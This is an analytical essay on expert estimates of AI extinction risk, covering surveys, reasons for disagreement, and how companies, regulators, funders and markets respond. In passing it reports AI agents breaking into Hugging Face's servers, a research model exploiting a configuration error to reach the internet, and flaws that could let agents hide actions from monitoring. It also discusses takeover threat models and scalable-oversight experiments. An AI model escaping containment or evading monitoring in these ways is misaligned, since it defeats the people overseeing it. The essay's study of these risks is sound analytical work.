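The dates are approximate because they depend on analysts' judgement. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts have to decide how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. The direction of the change is much more certain, because answers to a separate question moved the same way. Grace and colleagues report that the estimated date for machines able to do every occupation moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey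 to 2116 in 2023, and Portfolio gives 2098 for 2024.

Even a small change in the estimates could reverse a decision. The government in the earlier example should race for AGI only if the risk of a fatal accident is below 8%. If it had used the survey's median as its estimate of that risk, it would have raced in 2023 and stopped in 2024, but it would never have raced if it had used the mean.

### Why the dates moved more than the risk

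The simplest explanation is that the answers to these questions hardly depend on when the machines arrive. The older question assumes that the machines will exist at some point and sets no deadline. A researcher who thinks they have a 5% chance of causing disaster whenever they arrive should answer 5%, whether she expects them in 2061 or 2042.

A deadline of 100 years makes little difference. If new results raised her probability that the machines will arrive within a century from 80% to 95%, her estimate of disaster in that time would rise from 4% to 4.75%, and she would probably write 5% both times. The effect could be much larger over the next ten years. If her probability of arrival in that time rose from 5% to 20%, her estimate of disaster would quadruple, from 0.25% to 1%. None of the AI Impacts versions of the question has a deadline that short, so most of this change would not show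 up in the surveys.

Shorter timelines should still worry anyone who thinks society needs time to prepare. If those people gave the same answer as before, something else must have reassured them. The political response to AI reassured some worried participants in the 2023 adversarial project, and it may have reassured survey respondents too. Reassuring news should have lowered the mean estimates for both an "extremely bad" outcome and extinction or disempowerment. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the first mean fell but the second rose slightly. However, few people answered the extinction or disempowerment question in 2022, so a real fall may not have shown up in the mean.

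The respondents also changed. In 2023, AI Impacts began inviting authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, and the response rate fell from 15% that year to 10% in 2024. If everyone from the original two conferences had doubled their estimate by 2023, but two thirds of the sample were newcomers who gave half the old average, the mean would have stayed the same. AI Impacts hasn't shown that anything like this happened, but it can't rule it out by surveying a separate sample each time.

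Rounding may have exaggerated the rise in the 2024 median, and it probably hid smaller changes in earlier years. Someone whose estimate rises from 4% to 6% may well answer 5% both times. AI Impacts subtitled its report on the 2024 survey "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). The evidence that researchers now expect advanced AI sooner is much stronger than the evidence that they have become far more worried.

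Respondents also gave these answers nearly two years ago, in December 2024, 19 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. When asked what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may have shifted, but the two surveys asked different questions, and a researcher can come to favour a slowdown without changing her estimate of extinction risk.

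### Following the same people

Only repeated answers from the same people can show whether individuals change their minds, and few studies have collected such answers about extinction risk. The 22 participants in the adversarial project barely converged over eight weeks. The superforecasters' average estimate rose between two rounds of the conditional trees study, but mainly because of two people.

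The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is better placed to measure this, because it surveys its members repeatedly. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) divide the variation in the experts' forecasts into disagreement between people and each person's own uncertainty. Each accounts for about half, so about half of the variation would remain even if the experts settled all their differences. This result covers all of the panel's questions about AI, and the balance may be different for extinction.

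Several well-known researchers have publicly expressed more worry, but few have given probability estimates from both before and after the change. Joe Carlsmith did, going from about 5% to over 10%. In September 2026, Paul Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. He was talking about how soon the danger could come and gave no probability.

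Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, became more alarmed as his expected timeline for AI shortened, unlike the median survey respondent. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes a talk in which he said that researchers had expected AI to take decades or centuries, and that it might now take only a few years. He worries most that AI systems are starting to act as well as answer questions.

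An expert's new statement doesn't always mean a change of belief, and Hinton's are hard to interpret. He had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. In September 2026, he told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but insisted that nobody knows how to make one. If his earlier range was for a longer period, he may have come to think that much of the risk falls in the next ten years. Or he may only have been agreeing that Hubinger's figure, which was in the news that week, was sensible.

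Some figures from that month are much higher. For example, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) attributes to Marcus Williams of OpenAI an estimate of a 70% chance of extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Without an earlier figure from Williams, nobody can tell whether the estimate has changed.

Public statements are also a biased sample of experts' revisions. A researcher who becomes alarmed has a reason to warn people, while one whose estimate falls from 10% to 5% has little reason to announce it. More than half of the worried participants in the adversarial project lowered their estimates, but few people outside the project would have heard about it. Some experts may also feel pressure to understate their fears in public. Coxon claims that AI executives express fear in private but choose their words to sound sensible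 in the press.

The mood of the public debate is no better a guide to experts' estimates. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr, says the people predicting catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before the summer of 2026. Yet early in that period, AI Impacts recorded its highest median estimate for extinction or disempowerment.

### What separates worried and unworried experts

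Estimates may have changed so little partly because many AI researchers don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed people with postgraduate experience or published research in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 of them, mostly authors from one large conference, and 111 replied.

Just over three quarters (77%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They were divided on almost everything else:

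| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |

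Field sees two world views in the answers: AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. People who expect AI to remain a tool also tend to think that the risks are overstated and that turning it off will always be possible. But the respondents don't fall neatly into two camps. Field counts two beliefs as linked if their correlation is at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Also, 43% thought the risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% thought both.

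The least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety. A third of all respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. (Field writes elsewhere that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The two figures can't both be right, because the first implies that 37% knew at least a little about it.) But many also knew little of their own field's theory. For example, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, a basic idea in machine learning. Some of them may do practical work that requires little theory of either kind.

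Field's survey doesn't show whether reading about AI safety makes people worried, because people who are already worried may read more about it, and some study it for a living. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that Field belonged to, and their average answers are all consistent with a group of only seven people. Their opinions are a poor basis for conclusions about safety researchers in general.

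In the much larger AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar estimates to those who had barely thought about them. This is a reason to doubt that more knowledge would change many estimates. But researchers can think a lot about social effects without knowing the arguments about alignment, so Field could still be right that teaching them the basic concepts would help. The teaching might help them discuss the risk without changing how large they think it is.

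*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, looks at arguments instead of knowledge. It examines debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, and uses several language models to divide each side's reasoning into premises about definitions, facts, causes and moral values. The two sides differed about existential risk mainly because of their causal premises about design and emergence in complex systems. People who emphasise design expect a system to do roughly what its builders intended, while people who emphasise emergence expect it to develop behaviour that nobody planned. This is close to Field's division between tools and agents.

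The study found no significant disagreement about moral values, which suggests that evidence could help settle the dispute, because experiments can test claims about cause and effect. If developers repeatedly found unplanned behaviour that they couldn't remove, people who emphasise design would have a reason to reconsider. But podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and the arguments they give in public may not be what first convinced them. Agreement about the risk also wouldn't settle every argument about policy, because people who want to avoid extinction can still disagree about how much risk to accept in return for longer lives or greater wealth.

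### An experiment with an audience

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how hearing a direct argument for one evening affected people's views of the risk. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He gave a 13-minute talk, discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and then took audience questions.

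Before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges. Among the 89 people whose two answers the researchers could match, the median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, which is the smallest step it could move. Kestin and Soares report this as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the middle of each range. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer.

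The people who knew least about the subject changed the most. The table leaves out one person who had known nothing about it.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

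The fall among the experts comes from just two people, so it may mean nothing. The smaller changes among well-informed people don't show that they were stubborn, because someone who has already taken an argument into account has no reason to change her estimate when she hears it again.

The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, so the 50% starting point is weak evidence of what Harvard staff or the public believe. Other people might not show the same rise, since those who attend such an event may be unusually open to its message. Forty people also completed the first questionnaire but not the second. If none of them had changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who started would have been about 4.4 points.

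The study also had no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed without Soares's argument. The researchers could have had similar people fill in the same two questionnaires before and after a talk by a sceptic, or a talk about something else. Part of the rise could have come from answering the same question twice, or from a wish to agree with a speaker who had just spent an hour making his case. People gave their second answers at the end of the event, so the study can't show whether the change lasted a week. They became more confident in their estimates, but the study can't show whether those estimates became more accurate.

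### Why the estimates have been so stable

One explanation is that the evidence has been too weak to change many minds. To move from 0.12% to the worried group's 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. That would take eight independent findings, each twice as likely in the dangerous world.

Most of the news about AI has been about what it can do on a computer, but many sceptics' doubts are about other things. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, compares making a deadly virus to building with Lego without instructions. One wrong temperature or one step out of order can ruin it. A higher score in mathematics is barely relevant to that objection. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety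 engineer who is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complains that predictions of extinction aren't falsifiable. If nothing that happens in the next few years could prove a theory wrong, events in those years can't do much to support it either.

Another explanation is that people start from different base rates, which are their estimates of how often similar things have happened. In the adversarial project, the sceptics thought of slow historical change, while the worried participants thought of past extinctions. If both groups then saw a finding five times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, and responded correctly, the sceptics' estimate would rise from 0.12% to 0.6% and the worried group's from 20% to 56%. Both groups would have responded equally strongly to the evidence, but most people would think the sceptics had not moved.

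Different base rates therefore explain well why the two groups remain so far apart, but not why the worried group's estimates have also been fairly stable. People who start at 20% should change their estimates noticeably when they see strong evidence in either direction, yet that group's median fell by only five points in 2023. Either the evidence they saw was weak, or the good and bad news largely cancelled out.

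Group loyalty may also keep people from changing their minds. Field warns that the online debate has begun to turn tribal, with each side calling the other names. Both sides of the adversarial project gave weight to their peers' opinions, which could reflect loyalty or only trust in their peers' judgement.

Loyalty is a poor explanation for the AI Impacts results, because researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else and are unlikely to belong to either side. For most researchers, weak evidence and a question whose answer hardly depends on timelines are enough to explain why the median stayed at 5% for so long. Loyalty could matter more among people who argue about AI risk in public, because their friends and employers often share their views.

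Researchers could test whether loyalty affects estimates by showing people on both sides the same new finding, and telling a random half that it came from a group they trust and the rest that it came from their opponents. Everyone would need to see the full data, so that they had little reason to judge the finding by its source. If their estimates still depended on who they thought had done the work, loyalty would be the likely reason.

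## Whether companies, governments and funders act on the estimates

An estimate of extinction risk affects a decision only if a different estimate would have led to a different choice. Many public uses of the figures don't affect decisions in this way. Harford points out that people also make forecasts to start a conversation, attract attention or build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by heavily advertising his more successful forecasts.

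One decision that may have depended on a risk estimate was made during the Second World War, when physicists working on the atomic bomb wondered whether it could set the atmosphere alight. According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, the physicist Arthur Compton told her he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, later said the calculations had shown it was impossible, so Buck's account may be exaggerated. But the physicists could base their judgement on a calculation, comparing the energy that burning nitrogen would release with the energy it would lose as radiation.

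### Companies that warn and continue

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing became public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and gives Amodei's p(doom) as 10% to 25%. The warning is weak evidence that anyone at Anthropic used such a figure to make a decision. US companies selling shares have to disclose material risks, and investors can sue if they don't. But companies needn't say how likely each risk is, so Anthropic's lawyers could have written the same warning if Amodei's estimate had been 0.1%.

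Anthropic's spending commitments make it harder for the company to act on a higher estimate of extinction risk. NDTV's *IPO-Bound Anthropic Warns Of 'Existential Risks To Humanity'* puts its computing commitments at more than $800 billion, some running until 2045. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic must pay at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, whatever happens to its business, and that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of last quarter's revenue. If Amodei's estimate doubled next year, Anthropic would still owe the money and would need new models to earn it.

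Competition is one explanation for why companies keep building AI despite the risk. Anthropic tells investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less careful rivals. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve itself. Suppose a chief executive thinks the risk is 20% if every company continues, 19% if only his stops and 5% if they all slow down. Stopping alone would ruin his company and lower the risk by one percentage point, while a joint slowdown would lower it by 15. He could sincerely ask for a joint slowdown and keep building until he got it. He might do the same if he thought each of the three risks was a tenth as large.

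The expected benefits are another explanation. Even some of the ideal planners in Jones's models would accept a one in three chance of extinction in return for enough growth. A company has more reason than these planners to continue, because its shareholders receive the profits and bear only a tiny share of the harm. Insurance would normally correct some of this by charging riskier companies higher premiums, but Nolan reports that Anthropic doubts whether the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident. If nobody can sell that insurance, a company won't face higher premiums when its estimate of the risk rises.

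Leaders may also believe that somebody worse would take their place. Amodei called the arrival of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable" in a January essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). If he is right, a developer can influence only who builds it and how carefully. Christiano reasoned similarly when he joined OpenAI's board. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry wasn't on track to make the risk acceptable, and that he was joining because OpenAI could significantly reduce it "if OpenAI rises to the occasion".

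Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, objects that anyone who believed this warning would be "ripping the wires out of the walls". That would follow only if sabotage or resignation lowered the risk more than a seat on the safety committee does. But someone could defend taking the seat this way whatever their estimate of the risk, so outsiders can't infer Christiano's estimate from his decision to join. The same is true of executives who say they are building AI because others would build it worse.

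Leaders' responses to an offer of a joint slowdown would help distinguish these explanations. A leader who continues only because of competition should accept any agreement that others can't secretly break. One who wants the benefits soon should resist a long delay even if everybody else accepts it, and one who distrusts particular rivals should insist that the agreement bind them. According to Zvi, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. This fits the competition explanation, but Anthropic gives up little by saying it while an agreement looks unlikely.

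### What stopped training in 2026

OpenAI stopped some training twice in 2026. Its rules for such decisions, the Preparedness Framework, set thresholds for what a model can do. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Google DeepMind also uses "critical capability levels". Staff have to test the model to apply these rules, but they don't have to estimate the chance of extinction.

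| | Pause announced on 18 August | Pause in September |
|---|---|---|
| What came before it | The Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that the Astra model might reach the Critical level | A research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access |
| What OpenAI stopped | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run for longer | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, for 11 days |
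| What it did before resuming | Hardened and tested its research environments and expanded monitoring | Fixed flaws, restricted internet access and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems |

The August details come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, and the September ones from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Incidents and a test result explain both pauses without reference to an extinction estimate. The conditions for resuming also concerned security, so nobody had to show that the chance of extinction had fallen.

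The August pause was partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. The pause was still expensive, and OpenAI says its new security standards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But a company whose software had broken into somebody else's servers would have had good commercial and legal reasons to stop even if no one there worried about extinction.

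Estimates may have mattered earlier, when people decided which abilities the thresholds should cover. Someone who thought AI could never escape human control would have little reason to write rules about it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a category for loss of control, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Estimates could also affect release decisions informally. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic makes "judgement calls" about whether a model is safe enough to release, and executives' private fears could influence those decisions even if no one records a number.

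OpenAI resumed the September training on 1 October. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research said that in an earlier review they had found new weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

Christiano told an audience in Toronto on 10 November that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). He wants laboratories to stop work on better algorithms "right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). According to Wilkins, Christiano thinks a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as fast as possible, and he sees perhaps a 20%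 chance that within a year AI will have left people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally.

None of these figures is for extinction alone. The coin-flip estimate is the most useful to a board because it depends on a choice that a board can make. A director would also need his estimate for a slower path. He wants the pause to last until laboratories can protect their models and research secrets from theft (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence during a period of rapid progress, and the laboratories could no longer risk slowing down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. A very high estimate prompted his proposal, but the pause would end when security improved, as OpenAI's own pauses did.

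### Why nuclear regulators can use numbers

Axios observes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a nuclear reactor. Nuclear regulators set numerical targets for the risks they will tolerate. Under safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's existing risk of accidental death, an added risk of about one in two million a year. In practice, the commission aims for at most one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. For a whole site, Britain's nuclear regulator aims to keep the chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people below one in 100,000 a year, and ideally below one in ten million.

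The United States has about 94 reactors. If each just met the target, the chance of core damage somewhere in the country would be about 0.9% a year. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that everyone on Earth dies within a decade works out to at least 1% a year, which is close to the chance of core damage that regulators' target would allow nationwide. The worst US reactor accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, damaged a core but killed nobody directly.

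Engineers obtain the nuclear figures by dividing an accident into steps. In an invented example, a plant loses its outside electricity once in 25 years, its backup generators then fail one time in 1,000, and operators fail to restore cooling one time in ten. Multiplying these gives one accident in 250,000 years. The engineers repeat this for every route to an accident they can think of and add up the results. This is possible because grids, pumps and generators fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, and because they can use physics to calculate how long the fuel will last without cooling.

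The method can still fail. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside electricity and the tsunami it caused flooded the generators, so the first two steps were not independent. If we count only the reactors lost at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, five power reactors have suffered severe core damage in about 20,000 reactor-years. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, or two and a half times the US target. But regulators could see the discrepancy and demand better flood protection.

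AI developers could count how often the first step of a similar sequence happens, such as an agent getting out of a test environment. They have no data for most of the steps between an escape and extinction. Unlike a generator, AI can also search for ways to make the safeguards fail. In September, agents that OpenAI had set to test its defences found previously unknown software flaws. A failure rate measured on one model may therefore be far too low for the next.

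### Proposals for AI risk thresholds

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung compare capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which define the acceptable severity and likelihood of harm. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to choose capability thresholds, and then rely mostly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

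Regulators may have to turn a limit on risk into a rule about what a model can do, because the risk itself can be too small to measure. Suppose a regulator decides that releasing a model may add at most one expected death a year from a kind of attack that would kill 10,000 people. The model may then add at most one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of such an attack. If five groups attempt one each year, it may raise each group's chance of success by at most one in 50,000. No laboratory trial could measure an effect that small. The trial with 153 novices could barely have detected a doubling in the success rate on a typical task. The regulator could instead forbid the release of any model that reliably guides people through a step they can't manage alone. The original limit would have influenced that rule, even though nobody would measure the added risk directly.

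Koessler and her colleagues think regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds, because they have the most legitimate claim to decide what risks the public should bear. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI instead asks companies that sign it to define their own levels of risk by what a model can do, and lets them add risk estimates.

In 2025 Tegmark called on AI developers to calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, a figure he named the Compton constant. He argued that if several companies agreed on its value, governments would be willing to act. He had tried a calculation of this kind with Engels, Baek and Kantamneni in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had weaker AI models oversee stronger ones in four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. They then estimated how often oversight would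 succeed against a model 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, a gap at which the better of two chess players takes about ten points in every 11. The estimates were 52% for the debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games.

Tegmark puts the Compton constant, the probability of humans losing control of Earth to AI, above 90%. The games support his claim that oversight gets harder as the capability gap grows, but they aren't enough to derive that figure. He also has to assume that real oversight resembles the games, that developers would let so large a gap open up, and that an AI that escaped oversight would take over. The physicists of the 1940s had measurements for the equivalent steps in their calculation.

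### What governments have done

The clearest recent US intervention had little obvious connection with extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 12 June 2026 the government issued an export-control directive suspending foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. If the government had thought the models might cause extinction, it would presumably have restricted Americans' access too.

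Some politicians cite the extinction debate while recommending policies that don't depend on its outcome. The British politician Darren Jones called for an international treaty on superintelligence, noting that opinions ranged from fear of "the end of humanity" to dismissal of the warnings as "marketing hype". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes his conclusion that "either way, governments must now step in". This is the strongest form of harsimony's position. It is hard to defend for the lowest risk estimates, because if the warnings were only hype, a treaty would need some other justification.

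The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict a model's first public release on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Experts who expected this early pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others thought such voluntary restraint would make government action less likely. Both groups based their forecasts on capabilities and company behaviour. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-moving talking tree. Christiano's warnings concern the next year, so a government that began acting on them in 2028 would miss much of the period he is worried about.

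### A funder that paid for arguments

Funders have come closer to saying what would change their minds. In September 2022, the FTX Future Fund put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15%, assuming AGI arrives by 2070, and offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that moved its estimates past published thresholds. The cryptocurrency exchange that financed the fund collapsed two months later. In 2023, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran an AI Worldviews Contest with $225,000 in prizes. It asked for essays on the probability that someone develops AGI by 2043 and the probability that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe through losing control of AGI, assuming AGI arrives by 2070.

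Most of the six winning essays argued that the risk was lower or that advanced AI would arrive later. Quintin Pope won a first prize for arguing that human evolution gives no evidence that AI will suddenly become far more capable and escape its training. Another winning essay put the chance of deceptive AI arising by default below 1%. Froolow, whose advice to funders appeared earlier, won a third prize. The judges rewarded people who disagreed with the case for spending money on AI safety, which counts in Open Philanthropy's favour.

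Open Philanthropy's judges rewarded essays for informing their thinking, which an essay can do without changing an estimate. Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published how far the judges' estimates moved or named a grant that changed as a result. The Effective Altruism Forum question *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?* mentions a discussion in which people asked how the funder had updated its views. The questioner hoped that MTAIR, a project that was turning a map of the arguments into a quantitative model, might eventually show which decisions depend on the estimate.

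### Risk estimates and priorities among safety leaders

In a February 2026 survey, 59 AI safety leaders estimated the probability of extinction or permanent human disempowerment by 2100. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with a mean of 34% and the median of 25% mentioned earlier. They also rated whether their community should put more or less of its resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

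Respondents who feared extinction from AI still slightly preferred less work on misaligned AI taking over, with an average score of −0.14. The average for people using AI to seize power was +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. When asked which fields most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. Advocacy and policy ranked much higher.

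Respondents could have given these answers and still thought the risk was high. The survey asked where extra resources should go, so a respondent could consider misaligned AI the greatest danger but think that other dangers got too little attention. One respondent said that neglect had guided their answers. Others may have misunderstood the question. One critic also complained that the organisers had invited people with similar views and recommended essays about human takeovers. An organiser replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the essays.

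People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards less. The organisers didn't publish the same comparison for risk estimates, so the published results don't show whether someone who put the risk at 60% wanted different spending from someone who put it at 10%. Expected dates and risk estimates were only weakly related (a correlation of −0.25), so one can't be used as a proxy for the other. People at the meeting also broadly agreed that the field was short of talented people rather than money. If so, a funder whose risk estimate doubled might find few good new projects to pay for.

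### What interest rates reveal about savers

Halperin, Mazlish and Chow won the contest's other first prize for *AGI and the EMH* (2023). The EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, is the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. Ordinary people have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, or dead. If many people expected either, borrowers would have to offer more to attract savings, so real (after-inflation) interest rates would rise. Long-term real rates were low when the three economists wrote, so they concluded that markets didn't expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within 30 years.

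In a simple version of the theory,

real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + risk aversion × growth

The table assumes that savers discount the future by 1% a year and have a risk aversion of 1.

| What all savers believe | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Growth of 2% a year and no chance of extinction | 3% |
| Growth of 2% a year and a 10% chance of extinction within a decade | 4.1% |
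| Growth of 10% a year and no chance of extinction | 11% |

The argument is much better evidence about expectations of growth than about fear of extinction. A rate of 11% would be obvious, but even if every saver agreed with Hubinger, rates would rise by only about one percentage point. Ten-year real rates in the United States rose by about three points between 2021 and 2023, mostly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. If savers holding a tenth of all wealth agreed with him and the rest saw no danger, rates would rise by roughly a tenth of a point, which would be impossible to notice.

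A few well-informed investors can normally correct a price by betting against everyone else, but they can't easily do so here because nobody could collect on a bet after extinction. They could profit if other people became frightened beforehand, or they could borrow money to spend now, but lenders limit how much anyone can borrow for personal spending. Share prices are no more help. Zvi notes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically, so an investor choosing between them can ignore the possibility. Some people who take AI seriously may save more because they fear losing their jobs and want to own assets before their labour loses its value. This would push interest rates down and hide the rise the theory predicts.

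In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means that investors either came to expect slower growth or saw less chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or enormous wealth. Investors who thought each release brought catastrophe closer would not be expected to react in either way. However, there were few major releases in those two years, and other economic news may have affected yields in the same weeks.

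Soares behaves as the theory predicts. He thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, and he told an interviewer that he hasn't paid into his retirement account for a decade, according to Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*. Someone who put the risk at 10% would have little reason to do the same, because she would still have a 90% chance of needing the savings.
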